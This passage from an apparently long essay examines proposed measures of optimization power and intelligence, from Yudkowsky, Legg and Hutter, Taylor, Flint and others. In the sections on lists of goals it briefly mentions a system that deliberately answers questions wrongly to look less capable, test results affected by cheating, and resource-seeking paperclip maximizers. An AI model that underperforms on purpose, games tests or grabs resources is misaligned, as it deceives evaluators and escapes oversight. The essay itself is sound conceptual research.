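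Yudkowsky had also anticipated Razied's point about disordered goals. Suppose a switch determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows how it is set. Forcing it to the right setting means releasing a little disorder somewhere else, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat. The trade is worthwhile because people care about the switch and not about the photon. An agent that cared equally about every physical detail could never make such a trade, and Yudkowsky concludes that optimization would be futile for it. Most conceivable preferences may well be like that, but those of people and animals are not.

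### Working out what an agent wants

The measure requires a preference ordering, which agents do not usually supply. Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to infer what the agent wants, some to infer how powerful it is, and the rest to test predictions based on both. Assuming that there is an agent with these preferences is justified only if it makes the whole description of events shorter.

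Suppose an observer records whether the commuter catches the 8:15 train. If she were wandering at random, each success would have a 1 in 64 chance and would take 6 bits to record. Stating that she wants to catch the train and nearly always can might take 40 bits, but each success then takes almost none. The statement is longer than the 6 bits it replaces after one successful morning, but after twenty it reduces the record from 120 bits to about 40.

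The same accounting rules out most invented preferences. Thirty coin tosses could have come out exactly as some hidden mind wished, but stating the wish takes as many bits as stating the tosses. A coin that always lands heads is ruled out for the same reason as Dennett's lectern, because its supposed wish predicts nothing new. One reader of the 2008 posts remarked that without limits on the possible preferences, we could explain any behavior as optimization. Yudkowsky replied that most things worth calling optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them, and that things of the same kind, such as people, tend to want similar things. In evolution, one gene variant can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first, and he does not count this cycle as optimization.

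Yudkowsky contrasts a ball rolling down a mountain with a chess program on a reference page also called *Optimization*, which he edited in May 2026. He treats the chess program as an optimizer for much the same reason that Dennett ascribed a goal to one. Following the slope step by step is a better way to predict the ball's path, because someone who assumed the ball was trying to reach the bottom would not expect it to get stuck in a pit.

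People can sometimes recognize optimization without knowing what it is for. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien cables that turn out to be flexible superconductors able to carry huge currents at high temperatures. The cables would be very good at carrying electricity, whatever the aliens used it for.

He also treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimizer was at work, but a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected. Suppose we already know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits has a baseline chance of only one in 1,024, yet it is evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done much better. The score gives only the probability of doing this well without an optimizer. To weigh the evidence, we also need the probability of the actual outcome with one. The objection seems right, so the score alone cannot establish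 that an agent exists.

### From optimization power to intelligence

Yudkowsky holds that intelligence has to work across domains, so he does not equate it with the number of bits achieved in one domain. Deep Blue had a great deal of optimization power over a chessboard and none over anything else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work, whereas a person who has watched both might build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

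Intelligence also requires efficiency, or evolution would count as extremely intelligent. Natural selection produced both the bee and the beaver, but it needed billions of years and an enormous number of trials. Yudkowsky thinks that human engineers given the same time and number of experiments would make far better products. He therefore defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and proposes to measure efficiency by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition. Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory and processing power, and objected that these are resources the system uses, so they belong in the denominator.

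Without a correction for the resources used, as a commenter on *Optimization* observed, the best method for nearly any problem is to try every possibility. *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 discussion, contains a partial answer, which is to score the complete system with its actual hardware and deadline. A system that has to stop before its exhaustive search finds anything then gets no credit for the method. But the same program gets different scores after ten minutes and after ten years.

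The economist Robin Hanson objected to dividing optimization power by total resources. He recommended a production function, which describes how output on a task depends on each input and so shows how much the output would rise with a little more of one input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky grants that the division is "handwaving", a way of saying that resources matter. He compares a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion calculations, but he suspects that the second is much better designed.

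Comparing the minds with random guessing shows how much better the second could be. The best of a trillion random guesses will typically be about a one-in-a-trillion outcome, which is 40 bits. If each calculation were enough for one guess, the first mind might only be guessing. Two trillion guesses would yield only 41 bits, and reaching 80 would take about 10^24. Dividing bits by the number of guesses also makes a guesser look less intelligent the longer it runs. A million guesses yield about 20 bits and a trillion yield about 40, so the bits per guess fall by a factor of 500,000 even though the method hasn't changed.

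Hanson's alternative also has problems. Yudkowsky points out that economists can add up different inputs because markets price them, but those prices come from people who have already valued the inputs, so they don't help with questions such as how intelligent a whole economy is. Information is especially hard to add up, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. He says he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. This is much safer than dividing by the resources used, but it leaves many pairs unranked, such as two minds where one does better with an hour of computing and the other does better with a year.

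### Rare outcomes that are easy to reach

Suppose two maps each have a million squares, and one shows a single smooth hill while the other shows a mountain range with thousands of peaks. Reaching the highest square takes about 20 bits of optimization on either map. A walker who always steps uphill will reach it every time on the first map, but will nearly always stop at a lower peak on the second.

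A commenter named Toby gave a more extreme case. A program has to output ten million bits, and in one task they must all be the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the other task, the output must be an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though writing a good song is hard and a few lines of code can print ten million zeros.

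Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we see at once that a short program will do it. A mind that could only submit complete guesses and hear "right" or "wrong" would find it harder than writing the song. He thinks that what impresses people is complicated, and that we should build up to it from the simpler notion of optimization. Another commenter answered that the example depends on how little the tester reveals. If the tester scored each guess by how close it came, a mind could fix the bits one at a time and would finish the first task long before it could write the song.

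I think the objection still holds in a limited form after this exchange, because optimization power measures difficulty for an agent that guesses at random, and agents worth calling intelligent don't do that. In a clearer example from the 2012 discussion, a subtraction problem has one right answer among 2^100 candidates, and a logic puzzle with 100 yes-or-no variables has exactly one solution. Solving either is worth 100 bits, although a pocket calculator can subtract and some logic puzzles of this kind are extremely hard.

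The score also depends on how many worse outcomes someone includes. Suppose an agent wants to print the smallest number it can, and prints 0. If the printer can print any number of up to ten digits, and all are equally likely under the baseline, the 0 scores about 33 bits. If it can print up to twenty digits, the same 0 scores about 66. A commenter argued that finding the program that best compresses the human genome is probably no harder if programs can be up to ten gigabytes instead of one gigabyte, even though the higher limit adds worse outcomes and so raises the score.

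Both problems would be reduced by a baseline that gives more probability to outputs that short programs produce, much as Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments. If some program of 50 bits prints ten million zeros, printing them is then worth at most about 50 bits, and giving the printer more digits makes little difference to the value of a 0. However, someone again has to choose a reference machine. Such a baseline also describes what random programs would do, which may be quite unlike what would happen without the agent.

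A solution can also be much rarer than another but only slightly more valuable. The 2012 discussion includes the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. One reply was that this results from the problem, not the measure. If solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99, then one bit of optimization gets an agent to 0.99 and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. That is a fair defense of the measure, but predicting how much an agent will change the world also requires looking at the values.

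### Kings, peasants and passwords

A stupid king can bring about outcomes that a brilliant peasant cannot, so he has more optimization power. For some purposes this is the right ranking. Yudkowsky writes that if an AI wipes out humanity, it makes no difference to the victims whether it was "really intelligent". Someone worried about such an AI wants to know what it can do with the means it has.

Optimization power alone would be the wrong definition of intelligence, because a king would score highly just for having soldiers and a treasury. Hanson immediately asked how optimization power differed from wealth and power. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence also depends on efficiency, meaning how much is achieved with the resources available. The king no longer looks impressive once we allow for his resources.

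A later commenter described a case that is harder to handle this way. The village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein, and his advantage is knowledge. If we count the password as a resource, it's not clear why we shouldn't also count Einstein's knowledge of physics as one, which would leave little of his intelligence except how fast he learns. If we don't count the password as a resource, we have to call the idiot a genius. Chollet's definition deals with this by separating what a system knew beforehand from what it learned, but Yudkowsky's doesn't.

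The measure can also give a capable agent a low score because its preferences are undemanding. An AI that wants only to prevent a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss can never score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then surrounds a star with machinery to make sure that the coin is gone. Similarly, if an agent has one button that brings about the best possible world and another that produces a taco, pressing the first is worth vastly more bits, though both take the same effort. Yudkowsky hoped that measuring rarity would make it easier to compare minds with different preferences, but these cases suggest that such comparisons will often reflect the preferences more than the minds.

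### The world without the agent

A traveler in an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a friend. She cannot predict a single turn, but she can predict that they will arrive. To measure the friend's optimization power, she needs the probability of arriving if he were not trying to get there, and several answers are possible. Suppose that the route has ten intersections with three choices at each, and that only one sequence of turns works:

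| Baseline | Chance of reaching the airport | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| The driver turns at random | 1 in 59,049 | 15.8 bits |
| The driver wants to go elsewhere, but half of such trips pass the airport | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| Nobody drives the car | 0 | Infinite |
| What the traveler actually believes | 99% | 0.01 bits |

The last row shows why she cannot just use her own beliefs. She trusts her friend, so his arrival doesn't surprise her, and almost all of his measured power disappears. She has to ignore the fact that he is trying to reach the airport while keeping everything else she knows about the city, the car and his ability to drive. People can usually do this easily, but nobody has a general procedure for it. Such a procedure would probably have to pick out the agent first, so the measure could not be used to identify agents.

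The comparison also has a logical problem. If an outcome is a complete state of the world, it includes whether the friend exists, so no outcome in the world without him is the same as any outcome in the world with him. To compare the two worlds, somebody has to choose a few details, such as whether the traveler reached the airport, and ignore the rest.

Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) disagreed about how serious this is. One complained that, on this account, learning exactly how an agent works makes it less of an optimizer, as if an atom stopped being an atom once we understood it. Another replied that the measure is always conditional on no optimizer being present. Someone who knows the agent well will not be surprised by what it does, but can still say how surprising the result would be without it. This answers the complaint about knowledge but does not resolve how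 to choose the baseline.

Yudkowsky thought the dependence on a baseline largely explained why people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress. In his account, people treat the solutions that are obvious to them as the baseline and give credit only for doing better. A program that found a solution beyond any chimpanzee would therefore get no credit if a person could see the solution at a glance.

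Alex Flint's 2020 account does not use a baseline. Flint calls a system an optimizing system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The friend, the car and the city form such a system because the car can start from many parts of town and still end up at the airport, even if a road is closed. Flint does not need to separate the agent from its surroundings, and the range of starting points and disturbances gives some idea of how strong the optimization is.

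A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also optimizes by this test. *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, accepts this consequence and treats agents as the more interesting cases. It also discusses a bottle cap, which keeps water in a small space although hardly anyone would call it an optimizer. Flint's definition excludes the cap fairly well, because water that starts outside the bottle does not end up inside. But someone still has to decide which disturbances count, such as whether it matters that the friend can cope with a closed road but not an earthquake.

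### When the outcome is uncertain

So far each agent has achieved one definite outcome. Real agents choose actions without knowing exactly what will follow, and they sometimes get lucky. A person who wins a lottery at odds of a million to one has hit a 20-bit target by buying a ticket.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, by mattmacdermott, addresses this by defining the power of an action as the average number of bits over the outcomes it might lead to. An action with an equal chance of X4 and X7, which are worth 1 bit and 3 bits, then has a power of 2 bits. Averaging also solves a problem a commenter had raised about repetition. A machine that always puts an eight-state puzzle into its best state exerts 3 bits each time. Its total rises to 6 bits after two puzzles even though it has not become stronger, but its average stays at 3.

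Averaging leaves a deeper problem, which is that the score ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Achieving X6 for certain is worth 2 bits, the same as the gamble between X4 and X7. If the agent would find X7 ten trillion times as good as anything else, the gamble is far better than X6. If instead X6 is nearly as good as X7 and both are ten trillion times as good as the rest, X6 is far better than the gamble. The order of the eight outcomes is the same in both cases, so no score that depends only on the order could be right in both.

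Yudkowsky had recognized in 2008 that uncertain outcomes require a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, rather than just an ordering. These numbers are needed to calculate a plan's expected utility. He proposed measuring the share of all possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high as that of the chosen plan. But the judge has to supply the probabilities, and if a smarter mind has better ones, its plans would look worse than they are. The main sign of this would be that the mind kept doing better than the judge expected.

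### Attempts to include utilities

Utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to every utility or multiplying them all by 5 leaves the preferences unchanged, so a good measure should give the same answer afterward. Several attempts fail this test. One uses John Wentworth's result that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to making the world easy to describe in a suitable code, which suggests a measure in bits. Each extra unit of utility is exactly one extra bit in that code, so multiplying the utilities by 5 also multiplies the bits by 5.

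*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome. It replaces the baseline probability of outcomes at least as good as the actual one with those outcomes' share of the baseline's expected utility. If X0 to X7 are equally likely and have utilities of 0 to 7, the total is 28. X7 supplies 7 of that, or a quarter, so it scores 2 bits. Adding an outcome with a utility of minus one million and no chance of happening makes every possible outcome about a million better than the worst one. X7 then supplies about an eighth of the total, and its score rises to 3 bits. The post describes such additions as lowering the score, which is wrong for this example, but its objection still holds because an impossible outcome should make no difference.

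A stranger defect is that the formula gives an agent less credit for achieving the best outcome as that outcome becomes more valuable relative to the others. If X7 is worth ten trillion and the others are still worth 0 to 6, X7 makes up almost the whole total, so achieving it counts for almost 0 bits.

Follow-up work in August 2023 approached the matter from the other end, by listing what a measure based on utilities ought to do:

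1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to all the utilities leaves it unchanged.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
5. An action with a higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If an agent picks between two actions at random, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by the chances.

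Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, violates three of these conditions. It is not continuous, because a tiny change in utility can move one outcome past another in the ordering. It violates the fourth condition because an agent that changes nothing still gets whatever the baseline produces, which is worth 1.1 bits on average in the example with eight outcomes. It violates the fifth when, for example, three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Getting 3 for certain is worth 0.58 bits, while tossing a coin between 0 and 4 is worth 0.79 bits, despite its lower expected utility of 2.

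The main result is a proof that a measure satisfies all six conditions only if it is expected utility, with the zero set at the baseline and some choice of unit. In the example with eight outcomes, the baseline's expected utility is 3.5. If the unit is the difference in utility between X0 and X7, then achieving X6 scores 2.5/7, or about 0.36. This score is valid, but a reader could learn just as much from the utilities directly. The hope had been to find something like Claude Shannon's measure of information, which revealed much that was hard to see in the probabilities alone.

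Strictly speaking, then, the six conditions are compatible, and the impossibility lies in satisfying them with an interesting measure, which is an informal requirement. The unit may depend on the baseline and the utilities in complicated ways, so the proof does not rule out that some clever choice of unit would be illuminating. The conditions are also debatable. The fifth requires that robbing someone and getting away with it score lower than finding a menial job if the robbery pays less, even if it is harder. Anyone who wants to measure how hard an outcome is to achieve should reject that condition.

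Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up the sixth condition instead. The score is the size of the smallest change to the baseline that would produce an expected utility at least as high as the agent's action did. An agent that changes the world drastically for a small benefit gets credit only for the benefit. The size of the change is measured with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard formula for comparing probability distributions. If an agent wants a fair coin to land heads, raising the chance to 75% scores 0.21 bits and raising it to 99% scores 2.3 bits. Making heads certain scores infinitely many bits, which is hard to accept for a single coin. Comparing the two distributions in the opposite order would give 1 bit, so the flaw may be in the formula more than in the idea.

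In December 2025, researchers studying what an agent must know in order to optimize took up a theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved in 2000. It limits how much observing a system can help a controller reduce uncertainty about the system's final state. The number of extra bits of uncertainty the controller can remove, compared with acting without observing, is at most the number of bits of information it has about the system. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the only possible action is to press a button that reverses it. Without looking, an agent cannot make the lamp more likely to be on. With one look, which provides 1 bit of information, it can make sure the lamp is on. The theorem links optimization to knowledge, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues does for agents with many goals, although reducing uncertainty is not the same as reaching an outcome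 that the agent prefers.

None of these proposals has replaced the 2008 measure, and *Defining optimization* states that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. The May 2026 version of Yudkowsky's page still defines optimization power as how surprised we would be by the result if no optimizer were present. He has never claimed that anyone could calculate it exactly for a real problem. He compares it to probability theory, whose laws describe good reasoning even when people cannot do the calculations.

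## How lists of goals relate to optimization power

A goal is a set of outcomes, and a baseline gives every set of outcomes a probability, so we can calculate how many bits of optimization each goal on a list takes. A summary of Yudkowsky's 2008 post in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* defines optimization power this way, as how unlikely a process's goals would be to come about without the process. Converting goals to bits works well as long as the agent wants what is on the list.

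### Goals measured in bits

Suppose three safes have dials with 4, 1,024 and 1,048,576 settings. Each safe opens at one setting, and the baseline is one random spin of each dial. Opening the first safe is then worth 2 bits, the second 10 and the third 20. Maya opens the first two safes, and Tom opens only the third.

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Safes opened | 2 | 1 |
| Bits, if each wanted exactly the safes they opened | 12 | 20 |
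| Bits, if both wanted to open as many safes as possible | 12 | 2 |

Maya completes more goals, but Tom hits a much smaller target if he wanted the third safe in particular. If he only wanted to open as many safes as he could, any one safe would have been as good as another. The baseline opens at least one safe slightly more than a quarter of the time, so opening one is worth only 2 bits. Maya's score hardly changes under this goal, because when the baseline opens two safes, they are nearly always the first two.

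The difference grows with longer lists. Suppose someone opens 60 of 100 safes, each with four settings. Adding 2 bits for each opened safe gives 120 bits. But if the person wants to open as many as possible, any other 60 would have been just as good, and there are about 10^28 ways to choose 60 safes from 100. The chance of opening at least 60 at random is about one in 2^43, which gives 43 bits. Someone who spins every dial at random will open about 25 safes, which gives 50 bits by addition but only about 1 bit if we count every outcome at least as good.

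Adding up the bits also fails when goals overlap. In the earlier example, catching the 8:15 took 6 bits and catching it in dry clothes took 8. A commuter who boards dry meets both goals but exerts 8 bits, not 14, because the second goal includes the first. Goals like these are thresholds on a single scale. If she meets the first and misses the second, her result is worth at least 6 bits and less than 8, so the list gives a rounded value for her optimization power.

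The number of bits in a goal doesn't indicate whether skill can help achieve it. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that games range from fair roulette, which intelligence can't influence, through blackjack to chess. Winning a bet on a single number at a wheel with 37 pockets takes 5.2 bits, but every player has the same chance of winning it. A list that rewarded rare successes without repeated trials would therefore reward some people for luck.

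Bits also weight goals very differently from Legg and Hutter's formula. If the combination of the third safe has no pattern, a program that simulates the safe has to include the combination, which makes the program about 20 bits longer. The formula then gives this environment about a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have. Opening the safe therefore counts for a lot in bits but adds almost nothing to universal intelligence. Both results make some sense, because bits measure how unlikely one success was, while the formula measures how much that success contributes to an agent's performance across all environments, and knowing one combination is useless in nearly all of them.

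### An agent that wants something else

In *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor discusses a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. She argues that it would be a fallacy to call this AI stupid because it makes few staples. If a test's list of goals includes "make a million staples", the AI fails that goal however intelligent it is. Its optimization power is enormous relative to its own preferences but perhaps zero relative to the list.

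Taylor makes a similar complaint about Legg and Hutter's measure, which scores agents by the reward they observe. An agent that is extremely good at getting something other than reward will score badly. Tests of people have the same problem. A commenter in *Intelligence measures an agent’s ability to achieve goals in a wide range* mentions a child who works through Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test that involves finding the missing piece of a pattern, without much interest in it. The tester chose the goal, so a low score may only mean that the child was bored.

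A tester could offer the paperclip maximizer a thousand paperclips for every staple, which would make staples worth producing. But the tester would have to know what the AI wants and be able to provide it, and the reward would have to be worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the time. These problems don't arise if an agent really adopts whatever goal it is given. Taylor describes a system that deliberately answers questions wrongly. Its low accuracy would make it look unintelligent, although giving convincing wrong answers may take more intelligence than giving right ones.

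Optimization power is measured against the agent's own preferences, so the paperclip maximizer gets credit for its paperclips. But the same event can have very different scores depending on which preferences an observer attributes to the agent. Yudkowsky had described flipping a switch that saves the world and gives off a photon of waste heat. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether another mind might see a photon maximizer that hit the switch by accident. If the aim was to emit the photon, flipping the switch shows little optimization power, because almost any action gives off heat. Yudkowsky's rule for inferring preferences can usually decide between such descriptions, but only if the observer has seen the agent do more than flip one switch.

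### Goals that suit almost any agent

Taylor's solution is a list of goals that nearly every agent would want to achieve. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). He also argues that agents with very different final goals will have many of the same subgoals (the instrumental convergence thesis). Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the example of one agent that wants to fill space with happy civilizations and another that wants to fill it with giant cheesecakes. Both need matter and energy, and both would do better if they were smarter.

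Taylor therefore proposes, as a rough definition, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve such convergent instrumental goals. The paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer would both learn to harness the energy of stars, so they would get similar scores despite making different things. "Tends to" means judging an agent over many possible environments, so that one with a good strategy doesn't lose credit for bad luck in the actual world.

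This list still needs weights, because Taylor doesn't specify how much knowledge a given amount of energy is worth, and agents may reasonably disagree. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* defined a resource as something that can serve several goals and that an agent uses up by applying it to one of them. By this definition, whether something is a resource depends on the agent's final goal. Steel wire is probably more useful to a paperclip maximizer than to an agent that wants to prove theorems.

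Taylor's proposal also treats resources in nearly the opposite way from Yudkowsky's definition. Yudkowsky divides by the resources an agent uses, while Taylor gives credit for acquiring them. A gifted mathematician who wants a quiet life would score poorly by Taylor's standard. Testing agents over many environments would prevent someone from scoring well merely because he was born a king, but it would still favor ambitious agents.

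Taylor recognizes that some goals make agents score badly. An agent that wants to die as soon as possible won't gather energy first. A very impatient agent will spend what it has instead of investing it. Patience helps up to a point, but an agent with unlimited patience might waste its efforts on tiny chances of preventing the end of the universe. In these cases, the score partly measures what the agent wants.

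Other goals might make an agent score unusually well. Taylor imagines agents that believe in Newton's physics and want to arrange matter in certain patterns. Some of these patterns are working quantum computers, though the agents don't know it. Agents that build them gain far more computing power than agents that want other patterns, so they do better on the list without reasoning any better. Taylor calls the example strange, but something similar could happen with an agent that likes making varied and interesting things, since it is more likely to come across something powerful.

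Taylor also uses the definition to work out an agent's goals. Yudkowsky infers an agent's preferences first and then measures how well it satisfies them. She suggests measuring intelligence first, then comparing agents with the same score and asking whether the remaining differences in their behavior look like differences in goals. This could help with a mouse, whose brain probably contains no explicit statement of what it ultimately wants.

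The method is harder than it sounds, because many changes to an agent make it worse at everything. Suppose an agent can turn left or right and must then stay there forever. We can change its goals by assigning any two values to "left" and "right", such as 3 and 5. But the value of the starting point must equal the higher of the two, since the agent can choose. Changing only that number makes the agent's values inconsistent rather than giving it a new goal. Similarly, making an agent stop now and then to dig a ditch and refill it would lower its intelligence by Taylor's measure.

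### Objections to Taylor's list

One commenter on *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* argues that instrumental convergence is a theorem about intelligent agents and shouldn't be the definition of one. Acquiring resources helps only when an agent will have later turns in which to use them. An agent whose whole task is to answer one mathematics question has no later turns, but may still need a great deal of intelligence to answer it. Taylor replied that tasks with many turns, including those that would make AI dangerous, matter more in practice, and that someone might find a more general definition that also covers single questions. That is a good reason to use the measure when studying such dangers, but it doesn't answer the commenter's objection to the definition.

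Another commenter pointed out that agents observe and affect different parts of the world, so two equally capable agents may control different things. As agents become more capable, the parts they control overlap more. If this is right, Taylor's list works best for very powerful agents. A bee and a beaver share few subgoals beyond food, safety and a place to live, so comparing their success at shared subgoals would miss most of what each does well.

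A third commenter proposed measuring how wide a range of states an agent can steer toward, regardless of what it wants. Taylor asked whether a paperclip maximizer can steer toward a world without paperclips, since it never would. Perhaps one could separate the part that holds its goal from the rest and say that the rest could steer toward that world. The commenter suggested that an agent can achieve a goal if training it on that goal would lead it to succeed consistently. This definition ignores the agent's present preferences, and its results depend on how much training we allow. With enough training, a system that can currently do nothing might count as very intelligent.

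### Yudkowsky's eight criteria

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky set out what he wanted from a definition of intelligence. He labeled his criteria A to H.

| | The definition should | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A | Separate form from function | Anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, but knowing this doesn't help anyone build an airplane. |
| B | Give a quantity, not only a verdict | An engineer needs to measure lift, not just whether the machine left the ground. |
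| C | Avoid being parochial to humans | The Wright brothers would not have got far with a "Fly-Q" test based on the average pigeon. |
| D | Compare agents that want different things | Average utility can't do this, since utilities have no common unit. |
| E | Recognize intelligence by observation, without assuming what the system wants | A lottery could have "wanted" its winning numbers, but this is a very unlikely hypothesis. |
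| F | Respect creative shortcuts | Outside the rules of chess, a player can take the opponent's queen off the board by hand. |
| G | Ideally, provide an operational test | He offers no example and says that his own definition fails this criterion. |
| H | Fit clear cases | An entity that can enclose a star to collect its energy should score high, and one that couldn't build a wooden wagon should not. |

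A list of goals does best on G, because it is meant to be a test. It can also satisfy B if the results yield a score. Most lists do badly on C, and also on D when the agent doesn't want the things listed.

Yudkowsky concedes that G conflicts strongly with D and F. For a test to be operational, the tester has to specify beforehand which outcomes count as success. The test then measures agents by one set of preferences, so an agent that wants something else will look less able than it is. The tester also has to specify which moves are allowed in order to know what to watch. If an agent then finds a move nobody thought of, the tester has to either reject a creative solution or change the test.

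In a chess match used as a test of intelligence, one agent might win by playing well, another might bribe its opponent to resign, and a third might lose deliberately because it has bet against itself. A referee who enforces the rules of chess will pass only the first. If the referee accepts any route to victory, the second also passes, but the test now covers everything that might influence the opponent, including money. The referee would have to know about the bet to pass the third.

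The conflict with F matters in practice, since METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The conflict with D seems easier to avoid, since testers can use agents that accept the goals they are given, as long as those agents try to achieve them. Researchers have mostly kept the test. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats a mathematical definition of an agent's goals and beliefs as still to be found, and notes that people can measure time horizons in the meantime.

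Yudkowsky instead gave up G and accepted that nobody can measure optimization power exactly on a real problem, though there may be many ways to estimate it. In return, his definition allows for shortcuts, because any outcome the agent likes at least as much counts, however the agent brought it about.

The definition has trouble with H, however. The AI that surrounds a star with machinery to keep a coin from landing heads scores only about 1 bit, yet H requires a definition to recognize this kind of entity. The AI's score is low only because of what it wants, so optimization power doesn't fully satisfy D either.

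### The list inside Yudkowsky's definition

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization across domains, but deciding which domains count raises much of the same problem as choosing goals. In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Toby, who gave the earlier MP3 file example, asked for an example that measured intelligence and not only optimization power. He noted that Yudkowsky presumably couldn't mean all domains, given the no-free-lunch theorems.

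Suppose one agent exerts 30 bits of optimization power in chess and 5 each in cooking and negotiation, while another exerts 12 in each. The first has the higher average, at 13.3 bits against 12, but the second is better in two of the three domains, and its lowest result is 12 bits rather than 5. Measuring in bits gives the results a common unit, but somebody still has to choose the domains and decide whether a very good result in one can make up for poor results in others. The choice of domains could also change the averages, for example if chess were split into openings and endgames.

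Yudkowsky also used a list to discuss how quickly AI might improve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he admits that the narrowness of a target doesn't correspond closely to most things we can observe in history. For that discussion he prefers to define intelligence as whatever in brains can play chess, price bonds, invent guns and work out gravity by watching lights in the sky. He compares this to asking why fire is hot. It is better to start by pointing at the bright stuff coming from the burning sticks, because defining fire as the release of phlogiston, the substance that early chemists wrongly believed burning things gave off, already assumes an answer.

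The two approaches seem to work best together when the list identifies what needs explaining and efficient cross-domain optimization serves as a theory of what the items on the list have in common. If the theory gave a high score to something that could do nothing on the list, we would probably reject the theory. So a list can be useful without being a definition, much as people could recognize fire long before they understood it.

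### One name for two measures

Some writers treat Legg and Hutter's concept and Yudkowsky's as the same. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) suggested calling Legg and Hutter's definition the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. A year later, Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, did the same in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* He explained that the definition measures an agent's power to optimize the world according to its preferences, then divided that power by the resources used, as Yudkowsky does.

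Optimization power and Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence both measure what an agent achieves and ignore how it does so. But Legg and Hutter's formula uses rewards supplied by the environment, has no baseline, and doesn't measure achievements in bits. Optimization power depends on the agent's own preferences, so a paperclip maximizer could have a great deal of it and very little universal intelligence. Because the two measures are similar enough to share a name, readers need to check which one a writer means.

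Muehlhauser admits that his definition is vague, and in a footnote he suggests making it more precise by choosing standard distributions of preferences and environments, then measuring optimization power over both, with a penalty for using resources. The distributions would give more weight to the goals and environments people care about. For example, science would count more than abstract painting, and success in our solar system more than success inside a black hole.

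He points out that this resembles Goertzel's work. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) repeats Goertzel's earlier definitions and adds that each goal has its own natural time scale. An agent has perhaps minutes to catch a train and years to build a company, so the measure should cover the period appropriate to each goal. Muehlhauser's suggestion would answer Toby's question about domains, but the answer would be a weighted list of goals chosen by people.

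### Narrow goals and direct contests

Another way to combine the approaches would be to fix the environments and vary how narrow the goals are. According to a participant in one online discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman once suggested defining optimization power as the capacity to achieve narrow goals across a canonical set of environments. The participant added that this was far from a formal definition.

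Under this suggestion, the tester would presumably set goals of 5 bits, 10 bits, 15 bits and so on in each environment, and record the narrowest one that the agent achieves reliably. This would keep the test operational, since the goals are fixed, give results in a common unit, and exclude lucky successes. But the agent would have to accept the tester's goals, and, as with the two maps of hills, a 15-bit goal could be much easier in one environment than in another.

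Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who studies the theory of agents, commented on a related proposal to measure an algorithm's optimization power for many different goals and see how much it varies. Little variation would mean that the algorithm works about equally well for all the goals. Kosoy pointed out that some of the variation could be spurious. An algorithm that pursues a complicated goal has to contain a long description of it, and random programs rarely do. Success at complicated goals will then look rarer and be scored as more bits of optimization power, even if the algorithm works equally well for all the goals. She recommended correcting for the length of each goal's description.

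A more direct approach is to put two agents with incompatible goals in the same world and see which one achieves its goals. The person who proposed this thought that in a complex and uncertain world the winner would have to be good at many things, because nobody could program it in advance for everything that might happen. The test would not need a baseline or a list of goals. It would also measure who ends up in control, which may be what people worried about AI care about most.

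Contest results might not fit on a single scale, though. Agent A could reliably beat B, and B could beat C, while C beats A, as can happen among animals that prey on one another in a circle. No set of scores could then predict every winner. The critic who raised this suggested testing the agents on a standard set of environments instead, which is another list. Contests also miss abilities that don't bring agents into conflict. The proposal's author accepted that solving a problem for five dollars may take a lot of intelligence even if nobody else opposes it.

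Unequal goals create a further difficulty. If one agent wants a vase to stay whole and the other wants it broken, the second has a large advantage and may win despite being much less able. Chess players deal with a smaller version of this problem by taking turns playing white. Agents that accept the goals they are given could also swap sides, but a paperclip maximizer could not, because its goal is fixed.

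### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

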